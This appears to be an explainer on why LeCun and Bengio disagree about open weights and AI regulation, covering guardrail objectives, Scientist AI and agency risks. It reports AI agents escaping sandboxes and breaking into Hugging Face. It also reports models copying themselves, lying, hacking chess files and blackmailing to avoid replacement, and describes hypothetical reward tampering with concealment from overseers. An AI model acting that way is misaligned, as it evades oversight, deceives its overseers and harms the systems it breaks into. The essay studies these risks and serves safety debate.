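# Why LeCun and Bengio Reach Opposite Positions on Open Weights and AI Regulation

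## What do LeCun and Bengio disagree about?

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in their field, with Geoffrey Hinton. The three won it for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, in which a large network of simple computing units (a neural network) learns from data. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the period, about fifteen years ago, when the three laureates were trying to revive interest in neural networks and renamed them "deep learning".

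Since 2023, LeCun and Bengio have argued in public about what governments should do about powerful AI models. LeCun wants developers to release these models openly and governments not to regulate research and development. Bengio wants governments to license the most powerful models and require developers to show that a system is safe before they train it.

### The two men

LeCun became known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which made image recognition by machine practical. When he submitted his written *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) to a US Senate committee, he was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and had co-founded its research laboratory, FAIR. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* dates his departure from Meta to November 2025. He left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, where he is executive chairman, and he remains a professor at New York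 University. In a 2026 keynote at UN Open Source Week, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he explained that the company is betting that the next advance will come from systems that can cope with the physical world. In his second project, Tapestry, institutions around the world would train one open model together. Each would keep its own data and share only the numbers the model had learned from it.

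Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. LeCun credits Bengio's laboratory with making the field aware of "attention", a technique central to today's language models. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science for policymakers that 30 countries set up after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. He also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that tries to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million to it.

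In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) admits that he long played down colleagues' warnings about AI. He blames motivated reasoning, saying he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he concluded that the field was much further along than he had assumed and had no known way to control what it was building. LeCun did not draw the same conclusion from ChatGPT. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio adds that he already knew the technical arguments from books, but what moved him was the thought that his children and grandchild might not have a life in ten or twenty years.

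### Models, agents and the frontier

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word based on the words so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After the initial training, developers train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and behaves as an assistant.

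A world model predicts situations. In LeCun's definition it takes the state of the world at time *t*, together with an action that one imagines taking, and gives the state at time *t* + 1:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

where *s* is the state, *a* the action and *f* the function that the network has learned. Whoever has a good *f* can test a plan before carrying it out, by running a series of imagined actions through the model and looking at where they lead. LeCun holds that a pure LLM cannot do this.

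An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals and can affect the world. An LLM becomes one when a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and gives it a task. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI agents escaped their sandboxes (the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. Stanciuc cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

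A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. That level rises quickly. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, reminded US senators that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten. So a rule for "frontier models" covers different systems each year unless the law ties the term to a fixed measure.

### Degrees of access

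A model's weights, or parameters, are a very long list of numbers that encode what it has learned. Access to a model depends mostly on who has its weights.

With a closed service, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests and get answers, and the developer can watch for abuse, change the model or withdraw it. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, run it privately and modify it, and the developer cannot turn those copies off. Full open source also includes the training code and, on stricter definitions, the training data, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch. In his talk, Bengio places open weights roughly midway between a closed service and full open source.

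LeCun and much of the press use "open source" loosely, for models where only the weights are public. In his UN keynote, LeCun corrected himself mid-sentence from "open source AI platforms" to "open AI platforms". Publishing the weights is what matters most in his disagreement with Bengio, because a published model can't be recalled and users can remove its safeguards.

### Four kinds of rule

The word "regulation" is just as vague. It can mean at least four things, and a person can favour one and strongly oppose another.

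Rules on uses of AI bind whoever applies it to a particular purpose. LeCun likes to use cars as an example. Automatic emergency braking, which relies on convolutional networks, is now mandatory in Europe, and he credits it with a 40 percent fall in frontal collisions. The carmaker has to meet that requirement, not the researcher who trains an image-recognition network.

Duties on developers apply to the maker of a general-purpose model, whatever its customers do with it. The maker may have to test the model, publish a safety plan or report accidents. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, describes one such proposal, in which developers would report to an international body every security incident where an AI system escaped containment. The body would eventually make the reports public.

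Under liability, a developer may have to pay after someone is harmed and sues. Mandatory insurance brings part of that cost forward, because an insurer must price the risk before any harm occurs.

A permission rule requires a regulator's approval before a developer trains or releases a model, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine. It also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the model is safe enough. Under the other rules, a developer may proceed until someone shows a breach or a harm. A permission rule also gives the regulator the most power over open release, because a regulator that can refuse a release can refuse the publication of weights.

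### The two positions

Both men argued their positions at the United Nations in 2026, LeCun in the Open Source Week keynote and Bengio before the Security Council on 23 September. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* gives the full text of Bengio's speech. The two speeches compare as follows on the main points.

| | LeCun | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A handful of companies in the US and China stand between people and nearly all information | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control of AI |
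| Misuse for cyberattacks or bioweapons | Widely overstated | A global threat that needs international cooperation |
| Powerful models | Open platforms that anyone can adapt | Licences for frontier AI; nobody develops a system that could do large-scale harm |
| Task for governments | Support open platforms and encourage institutions to build them together | Require proof of safety before training and deployment, incident reports and liability insurance |
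| Urgency | Human-level AI is much more than two or three years away | The dangers are "real and imminent" |

Bengio and LeCun differ in the same way over the July break-in, which Bengio treats as evidence about AI agents and LeCun as evidence about OpenAI's engineering. Bengio told the Council that the agents had acted against instructions and had done things that would be crimes if a human did them. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents did what people had asked of them and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

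Both men's positions are somewhat less one-sided than they appear in the table. LeCun opposes rules on research and development because he expects them to end in "regulatory capture", where the leading firms shape the rules to keep competitors out, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. But he does not reject all governance. At his Senate hearing he urged governments to agree on common AI standards, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing* (2023). Bengio grants that open weights speed up research, including safety research, and that they spread power. His own group works with openly released models.

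Both men also fear concentrated power. LeCun's worst case is that a few companies control AI, and Bengio lists power concentration as one of three global threats. But LeCun thinks heavy rules would bring that concentration about, while Bengio thinks private companies already make decisions that affect everyone without any public check. In April 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a public agency should oversee them.

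### The dispute since 2023

- 31 May 2023: Bengio says that he feels "lost" over his life's work, in an interview covered by Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*.
- 25 July 2023: Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, tells a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that all three laureates have revised their estimates of when AI will reach human level.
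- 19 September 2023: LeCun tells the Senate Intelligence Committee that ideas, code and trained models should circulate freely, in the summary of NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*.
- October 2023: the two men debate extinction risk under a Facebook post by LeCun, an exchange that The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* recounts.
- Late October 2023: LeCun accuses the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of fear-mongering and lobbying, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).
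- 6 December 2023: Bengio submits a statement to a Senate forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios".
- 2024: they take opposite sides on SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models.
- Late 2024: LeCun argues for open-source AI before the UN Security Council.
- January 2025: the first International AI Safety Report appears, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* notes.
- June 2025: LawZero launches.
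- September 2025: Bengio tells the Security Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, on the record of United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.
- November 2025: LeCun leaves Meta.
- January 2026: Bengio says that his optimism has risen "by a big margin", thanks to his technical work, in an interview with Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*.
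- Mid-2026: LeCun, at UN Open Source Week, likens limits on access to AI to limits on the printing press in the 15th century.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
- 23 September 2026: Bengio calls for licences at the Security Council, which also hears the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.
- 1 October 2026: Fortune publishes LeCun's "zero concerns" interview.
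- 8 October 2026: Bengio urges researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.
- 12 October 2026: LeCun, in Seoul, calls an AI takeover science fiction and opposes a slowdown, as 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports.
- 13 October 2026: Bengio and Hinton join more than 400 scientists in the open letter on containment failures.

### The puzzle

LeCun and Bengio agree that LLMs are not a sound foundation for more powerful systems. Bengio compares an LLM's training to an actor's, because the model learns first to imitate people and then to please them. He says either stage can teach it to deceive. LeCun objects that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of their actions, although he said in Seoul that developers can tune an LLM to withhold dangerous answers.

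Their remedies are also similar. Both would build AI around a learned model of how the world works, and both want safety to come from the design itself. LeCun proposes objective-driven AI, which plans its actions to meet stated goals within built-in limits. Bengio proposes Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. They also agree that machines will one day match people in every domain; LeCun says there is "no question" about it. In Seoul, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Bengio also uses aviation as a model, but he uses it to argue for licensing. Since they largely agree about the technology but want opposing laws, there must be premises that only one of them accepts.

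## Why does LeCun think AI with objectives can be controlled?

LeCun's argument that people can keep advanced AI under control is about a kind of machine that nobody has finished building. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) described it as a set of modules that predict the results of possible actions and choose the best one. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) presented the design under its current name and described its main safety feature, the guardrail objective. This is a fixed term in the machine's goals that counts against harmful plans.

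### The parts of the design

A perception module turns data from cameras and other sensors into *s*₀, an abstract description of the current state of the world. The world model, *f*, predicts how an imagined action would change that state. An actor proposes sequences of actions. A cost module assigns every real or imagined state a single number, which LeCun likens to discomfort, and the machine acts to keep that number low.

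The cost has a fixed part and a learned part:

$$C(s) = \mathrm{IC}(s) + \mathrm{TC}(s), \qquad \mathrm{IC}(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)$$

Engineers build in the intrinsic cost (IC), and training never changes it. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for overheating, overload and a low battery, and also social terms that raise the cost when humans are in pain. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also mentions a term that penalises breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour. The trainable cost (TC) learns from stored experience to predict the intrinsic cost that tends to follow a given state, so the machine doesn't have to simulate the far future every time.

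LeCun insists that IC must stay fixed, because a machine that could relearn its basic drives might drift into bad behaviour. But another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights *uᵢ* so that the machine can focus on different subgoals, and a guardrail whose weight falls to zero has no effect. To be safe, the design would have to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrails' weights.

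LeCun favours a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) for the world model. A JEPA predicts an abstract description of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact pixels of a video. In their conversation, LeCun and Manyika compare this to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and ignores the individual molecules. This abstraction affects safety because a guardrail can only measure harms that the description still includes.

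Planning is a search. The actor proposes actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, the cost module adds up their costs, and the actor revises the actions until the total stops falling. With the task and the guardrails written separately, the machine looks for the actions that solve

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \Big[\, C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t) \Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

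The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail cost applies at every step, so a dangerous step counts against a plan even if the plan ends well. The machine then carries out the first action in the plan, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine learns the world model and part of the cost.

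A stricter version turns the guardrails into limits:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} C_{\text{task}}(s_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for every guardrail } k \text{ and every step } t$$

A large enough gain on the task can outweigh a cost, but it can't outweigh a limit. LeCun's slides use the first form.

This kind of planning should already prevent some accidents. LeCun points out that a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that driving too fast into a turn can cause a skid, while a person foresees the skid and slows down.

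But LeCun's machine does not always plan. Planning occupies its only world model, so the 2022 design also trains a faster policy module to imitate finished plans and act directly on what the machine perceives. In that mode, the machine chooses actions without using the world model or the cost, so the guardrails affect its actions only through the plans the policy module learned from. The machine is then relying on trained habit, which is what LeCun objects to in LLMs.

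### A robot with a knife

LeCun told his Harvard audience that no robot can clear the dinner table, a task any ten-year-old can learn. Suppose a robot could. A carving knife is on the table, the sink is in the next room, and a toddler is sitting on the floor in between. The task cost is one point for each second until the table is clear and the robot's hand is empty, or 100 points if the robot leaves the knife where it is. The guardrail cost is 200 points for each second the robot holds the knife within a metre of a person.

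| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the sink, passing the toddler for two seconds | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| Go round the other side of the table to the sink | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Leave the knife on the table | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Without the guardrail, the robot would go straight past the toddler, at a cost of 20, instead of taking the detour. Nobody programmed the detour, and if someone moved the furniture, the same two costs would produce a different route. LeCun therefore considers it simpler and more robust to design an objective than to design behaviour.

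The penalty works only if it is large enough. At 5 points a second instead of 200, the direct route would total 20 + 10 = 30 points, and the robot would again walk past the toddler. A limit would rule out that route regardless of its total. But if the toddler runs up to a robot that is already holding the knife, every available plan breaks the limit, and the engineers need another rule for that case.

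Suppose the toddler's ball has rolled to the far side of the table. The toddler is about to crawl after it, but the world model predicts the toddler will stay put. The robot puts the cost of the detour at 35 and sets off, and the knife is within a metre of the child for three seconds. Those seconds add 600, so the true cost is 635. The guardrail was correct and the search worked, but the world model's prediction was wrong.

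Planning again after each action would help if the robot could do it fast enough. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) cites planning times of 16 seconds per action with V-JEPA 2, a JEPA model, and about four minutes with a rival model that generates the details. Even 16 seconds may be too slow, since a crawling toddler can move a long way in that time.

LeCun also wants the world model to predict several possible futures, so that the planner can minimise either the average cost or the worst-case cost. If the model predicts a 10 percent chance that the toddler will crawl after the ball, the detour has an average cost of 35 + 0.1 × 600 = 95, slightly less than the cost of 100 for leaving the knife on the table. The detour's worst-case cost is 635, so a robot that minimises the worst case leaves the knife on the table. Neither method helps if the model's predictions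 don't include the toddler moving.

The other kind of failure can happen even with a perfect world model. Suppose there is a low bench beside the table. The robot can put the knife on the bench in ten seconds, which clears the table and empties its hand without it ever holding the knife near anyone. The total cost is 10, the lowest of all. The world model may even predict that the toddler will climb up and take the knife, but the total stays the same because the engineers wrote no cost for a knife within a child's reach.

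They can add one, and then others for hot pans and bleach. The list might eventually be good enough for a kitchen, but completing it seems much harder for a machine that can do whatever a person can do.

### Why LeCun calls LLMs "intrinsically unsafe"

LeCun made this charge in May 2026 on the Unsupervised Learning podcast, in the episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* lists a chapter called "LLMs Are Intrinsically Unsafe". He thinks the fault lies in how an LLM produces its output, so he doubts that more training can make one reliable.

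An LLM picks one piece of text after another, without having to predict what its output will do in the world and check that prediction against a guardrail. This matters more once developers turn LLMs into agents. In a lecture that April, LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

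Developers therefore have to rely on further training to make an LLM safe. LeCun objects that the number of possible prompts is infinite, so training covers the common ones but misses a large number of rare ones that nobody thought of. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said the systems he wants would be safe "by design", whereas LLMs depend on fine-tuning.

He has also given a mathematical argument. Suppose that each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

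$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If *e* = 0.001, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37 percent of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1 percent. LeCun concluded that LLMs are "not controllable" and that only a major redesign could fix them.

This is the weakest of his arguments. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, but a model can notice a mistake and correct it. In 2024 LeCun's slides listed mathematics among the things LLMs were bad at. By October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI can prove theorems, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site JRJ. A proof is a long chain in which one false step can ruin the result, so errors can't accumulate as the formula requires.

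LeCun's reply, as he told Manyika, is that a system is no longer a pure LLM if it produces many candidate answers and uses a second network to pick the best. If so, his criticism applies most clearly to pure LLMs, and developers increasingly build other components around them.

The long-tail argument is stronger. It may also apply to LeCun's own design, because a world model learns from examples too, and so does any guardrail that has to detect something as vague as distress.

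### Why he is optimistic

LeCun does not expect intelligent machines to seek power. He thinks people seek it because evolution made them a social species, and that intelligence alone doesn't create that drive. In his design, engineers write the intrinsic cost, which determines what the machine pursues. If they include no reward for dominating people, the machine won't have that goal.

He also expects AI safety to improve through engineering, as aviation safety did. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he said guardrails would make future systems "safe by construction" and compared the risk to that of flying. In that summary, he credits regulation as well as careful engineering.

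He takes the same view of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In Seoul he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks.

Unlike a guardrail objective, though, a better sandbox puts the safety outside the model. It could work even for an LLM that is itself unsafe, but a competent operator has to maintain it.

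The comparison with aircraft assumes that engineers can learn from failures. A crash kills a limited number of people and leaves wreckage to examine, and the next aircraft is safer. Bengio worries about failures that people might not be able to correct.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full time on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, has written a detailed critique of the 2022 design. He agrees that it might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves the hard technical problem of what exactly to put in the intrinsic cost.

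He starts with the drives that LeCun suggests, among them hunger, pain and curiosity. Hunger in a robot might be a cost on low battery charge. If the robot can work out that people might refuse to recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by making sure they can't refuse, which it could do by persuading them or getting its own power supply. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to escape human control. Nobody has to write a cost that rewards domination, because controlling people helps achieve many other goals.

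Byrnes argues that removing those three drives would not be enough. The machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a harmless goal such as designing a better solar cell is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off.

LeCun's design also includes drives that should benefit people, such as a reward for joy in nearby humans. He describes these drives in a few phrases, so Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer might build one. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for whether someone nearby is happy, in pain, or praising the robot. Engineers train a neural network to reproduce the scores, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

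The planner now searches for whatever the frozen network scores well, which could include people on a heroin drip thanking the robot for keeping it running, or a doctored video that happens to fool the network. Keeping the network fixed prevents drift but also preserves its mistakes. The trainable cost adds a second weak point, because it has to judge plans unlike anything in its training data. A planner compares a huge number of possible actions and picks the one with the lowest cost, so it tends to find a network's errors, even rare ones that might not matter much in ordinary use.

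Byrnes admits LeCun may have had something else in mind. He also thinks a solution probably exists, because most human brains contain some mechanism that makes people care about others. But he claims nobody yet knows how to write it down.

LeCun could partly answer this by pointing out that a guardrail doesn't have to measure kindness. A rule about knives and distances needs only geometry, and engineers can test it thoroughly. A few dozen such rules may be enough for a warehouse robot or a parking system, in which case Byrnes's problem hardly arises. But LeCun wants assistants with at least human-level intelligence, and these could cause harm through persuasion, money or new technology, which geometry can't measure.

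LeCun's broader answer is to iterate by building simple versions, seeing what goes wrong and improving the objectives. Byrnes doubts that this would be straightforward even with a failing example to study, because machine learning has no general way to make a network reliable on inputs chosen to fool it. Byrnes's argument is stronger on this point, because LeCun has explained where the safety terms fit in the architecture but hasn't specified them for a general-purpose system.

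### What the evidence looks like in late 2026

AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" as one of four properties that its systems are meant to have, but it has given outsiders little to judge that aim by. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, names AMI Labs as the leading example of secrecy in the field. In the May podcast, as Video Highlight summarises it, LeCun expected demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months (May to November 2027). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that studies from LeCun's circle in late May found current models still brittle.

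The more useful evidence comes from robotics researchers who have added safety checks to JEPA models. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) note that a world model's predictions do not directly show whether a robot will respect physical limits. They leave a trained JEPA model unchanged and attach two models to it. One uses the JEPA model's predictions to estimate future motion, and the other finds dangerous areas in the current camera image.

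They then measure how far off the motion predictions tend to be and add a matching safety margin around each new prediction. A "shield" checks whether every candidate plan, including its margin, stays within the physical limits. The system succeeded 84.4 percent of the time when parking a car, 82.3 percent when parking a tractor-trailer, and 99 percent in a photorealistic environment. The researchers observed no violations of the limits in any of these tests.

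This supports LeCun's basic idea, because explicit limits kept a planner with a learned world model safe. It also shows how much has to be added to the world model before the limits work. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* likewise adds separate risk estimates, because a plan that ends close to the goal in the model's abstract description may still be dangerous. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) goes further and offers guarantees, which hold with a stated probability, for planning with a JEPA model that learns from raw pixels.

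Margins based on past errors are reliable only when new situations resemble the old ones. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a system with no violations in *n* independent trials could still have a true violation rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Most importantly, the researchers knew before they started that harm in a car park means hitting something, so they did not have to solve the problem that Byrnes describes.

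### From controllable AI to open weights

Even if LeCun is right about objective-driven AI, it doesn't follow that developers should publish the weights of today's models. Those models are LLMs, which LeCun says can't be controlled. In the Harvard lecture, he presented Meta's Llama 2 as a free and open model on one slide and called LLMs "doomed" on a later one.

The design in LeCun's 2022 paper requires that nobody be able to modify the intrinsic cost from outside, but anyone who downloads an open model can modify any part of it, including the guardrails. Guardrail objectives could still protect users who leave them in place and prevent accidents, but they would not stop a person who wants to cause harm and knows how to edit the cost module.

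LeCun therefore needs a further premise to argue that AI should be released openly because it can be controlled. That premise could be that current LLMs are too weak to do catastrophic harm, which he also believes, or that keeping AI closed is more dangerous than releasing it. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else. Someone could accept either premise and still think that guardrail objectives will never work.

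## Why does Bengio think agency is the danger?

LeCun trusts machines with objectives because engineers write the objectives, but Bengio worries about goals that nobody wrote and about what a capable machine would do to achieve almost any goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument and proposes building powerful AI that has no goals. *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio's slides for California legislators, attributes every loss-of-control scenario to agentic AI.

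### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and his co-authors break agency down into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move or speak, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.

Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a spam filter that only estimates how likely each message is to be spam is not. The filter would gain a small preference if its makers counted a missed spam message as twice as bad as a false alarm.

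The paper claims that a system needs all three properties to threaten human control, so removing any one of them would remove most of the risk. By this definition, an LLM isn't goal-directed after its initial training, because it only models which text comes next. Developers add goals when they train it to follow instructions, and a user can add one by describing it in a prompt. The claim therefore applies better to accidents than to misuse, because a person with a harmful aim can supply the missing goal.

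### Where unintended goals come from

Developers train today's models to imitate people and then to earn rewards. Bengio and colleagues think each method can produce goals the developers didn't choose.

An LLM learns to continue text written by all kinds of people, including people who lie or seek power. The prompt affects which kind of person it imitates, so it may act on a goal that isn't in its instructions because a person in that situation would probably have that goal. Like LeCun, Bengio and his co-authors doubt that further training can cover every context, and users keep finding prompts that get around it.

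In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's behaviour, and training adjusts the model to score higher. The score may leave out something its designers care about. For example, an AI rewarded for making deadly diseases less common could get a perfect score by killing everything that can fall ill.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training score is correct. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

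The paper's most speculative step is reward tampering. An agent that understood its own training might work out that each reward is a number in a computer's memory, and that changing the number would bring more reward than doing the task. Bengio and his co-authors compare it to a bear that does tricks for fish as a cub and takes the fish once grown. People would stop the tampering if they noticed, so the agent would benefit from hiding its plan until it could keep control of its computer. The paper cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, tampering maximises long-run reward.

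But the proof describes an ideal reward-maximiser, and trained agents may not pursue reward at all. The agent in the coin game, for example, learned to reach the end of the level even when doing so brought no reward. Bengio can keep his conclusion without the proof, because imitation and badly specified rewards are already two sources of unintended goals.

LeCun could accept most of this as a criticism of LLMs, which he also distrusts. The next step is harder for him to accept because it also applies to goals that engineers write on purpose.

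### Why almost any goal could lead to conflict

Like Byrnes, Bengio and his co-authors argue that self-preservation and power help with nearly every goal. They add that a weak agent with a self-preservation goal does better by appearing obedient. They expect any deal people strike with such an agent to hold only while it still needs or fears people.

Bengio's slides list experiments in which models have behaved like this. In December 2024, Apollo Research told models that a new version would replace them, and some copied themselves over the new version's files and then lied about it. Palisade Research found that a model losing to a stronger chess program hacked the files that held the board. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In his blog post introducing LawZero, Bengio saw an implicit drive for self-preservation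 in such results.

The experimenters designed these situations to bring out the behaviour, so the results show that models can behave this way but are little evidence of how often they do. The results also don't establish the cause. A model might reason that it needs to survive to finish its task, or it might imitate the many stories about machines that resist being switched off.

LeCun replied to the break-in at Hugging Face by saying that the agents did what people had asked of them. That is compatible with Bengio's argument, because an agent that completes its task by means its users would have forbidden has a badly specified goal.

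The 2025 paper argues that greater capability should make this worse because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once someone optimises for it. In one (probably invented) story, a nail factory given a quota by number made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. When managers changed the quota to weight, it made a few enormous ones. Similarly, an AI that can search through more plans will find more ways to raise its score, including some its designers never considered. It may also hide them better and do more damage if it escapes human control.

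In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Bengio said that researchers see more deception and self-preservation as models get better at reasoning and planning. But better models also get harder tasks and more tools, so the increase doesn't prove that capability itself makes a model's goals worse.

Bengio's slides describe the severity of a catastrophe as extreme and its likelihood as unknown. He concludes that, under the precautionary principle, nobody should run the experiment until there is good reason to think it is safe. The paper also cites surveys in which many machine-learning researchers gave catastrophic outcomes from superhuman AI a chance above 10 percent. Such surveys are weak evidence of the true probability, so the argument depends mostly on the severity. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny, as LeCun does, can accept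 that agents sometimes misbehave and still reject the precaution.

### A system that explains and predicts

Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is intelligent but has no goals and only limited ways to act. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions with probabilities. Bengio calls the first part a world model. It differs from LeCun's world model, which predicts abstract states, because its theories are causal explanations in words or formulas.

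The design favours theories that are short and fit the data well:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\, P(D \mid T)$$

where *T* is a theory, *D* the data and *L(T)* the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Ten extra bits divide a theory's prior weight by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Bengio and his co-authors expect this to count against theories that contain a hidden agenda, since the agenda takes extra bits to describe, but they say the problem needs more research.

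To find the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*, the system averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

No computer could go through every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum. More computing power should bring the network closer to the right answer. Bengio expects agents, by contrast, to become more dangerous with more computing power.

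The training is supposed to prevent the network from picking up goals. Before training, software labels each claim with its source. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data records that the company said so on a certain date, but leaves open whether the product is safe. The network can then learn why people say things without learning to talk like them.

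The developers also never reward the network for what happens after people read its answers. This addresses an old worry that a machine built to predict accurately might try to make the world more predictable. The training score depends only on a fixed set of data, so changing the world would not improve the score.

A forecast can still affect events by accident, for instance by discouraging a candidate's voters. To address this, the designers ask the network to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer. The network also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over time.

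### A software patch that the guardrail blocks

As a predictive guardrail, Scientist AI checks the actions another AI proposes. It estimates the chance that an action would break a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule, and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold.

*AI Safety* mentions an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the software runs a hospital, and the hospital allows at most a 1 percent chance of serious harm to a patient. The predictor isn't sure what the patch does, so it considers several explanations (the numbers are invented):

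| What the patch does | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the screen layout | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Also alters the check on drug doses | 8% | 20% | 1.60% |
| Also turns the check off on some wards | 2% | 50% | 1.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.69% |

The guardrail blocks the patch because 2.69 percent is above the limit. A system that used only the most likely explanation would have put the risk at 0.1 percent and allowed the patch. Likewise, if a rule doesn't make clear whether "harm" includes an hour without access to patient records, the guardrail has to account for both readings.

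Blocking can also be dangerous, for instance if the patch closes a security hole. LawZero's 2026 version of the guardrail therefore compares the risk of acting, *p*₁, with the risk of holding back, *p*₀. It blocks when

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where α is the threshold. If leaving the old software in place carries a 2 percent risk, the difference is about 0.3. If it carries a 0.1 percent risk, the difference is about 3.3. With α = 1, the guardrail would allow the patch in the first case and block it in the second.

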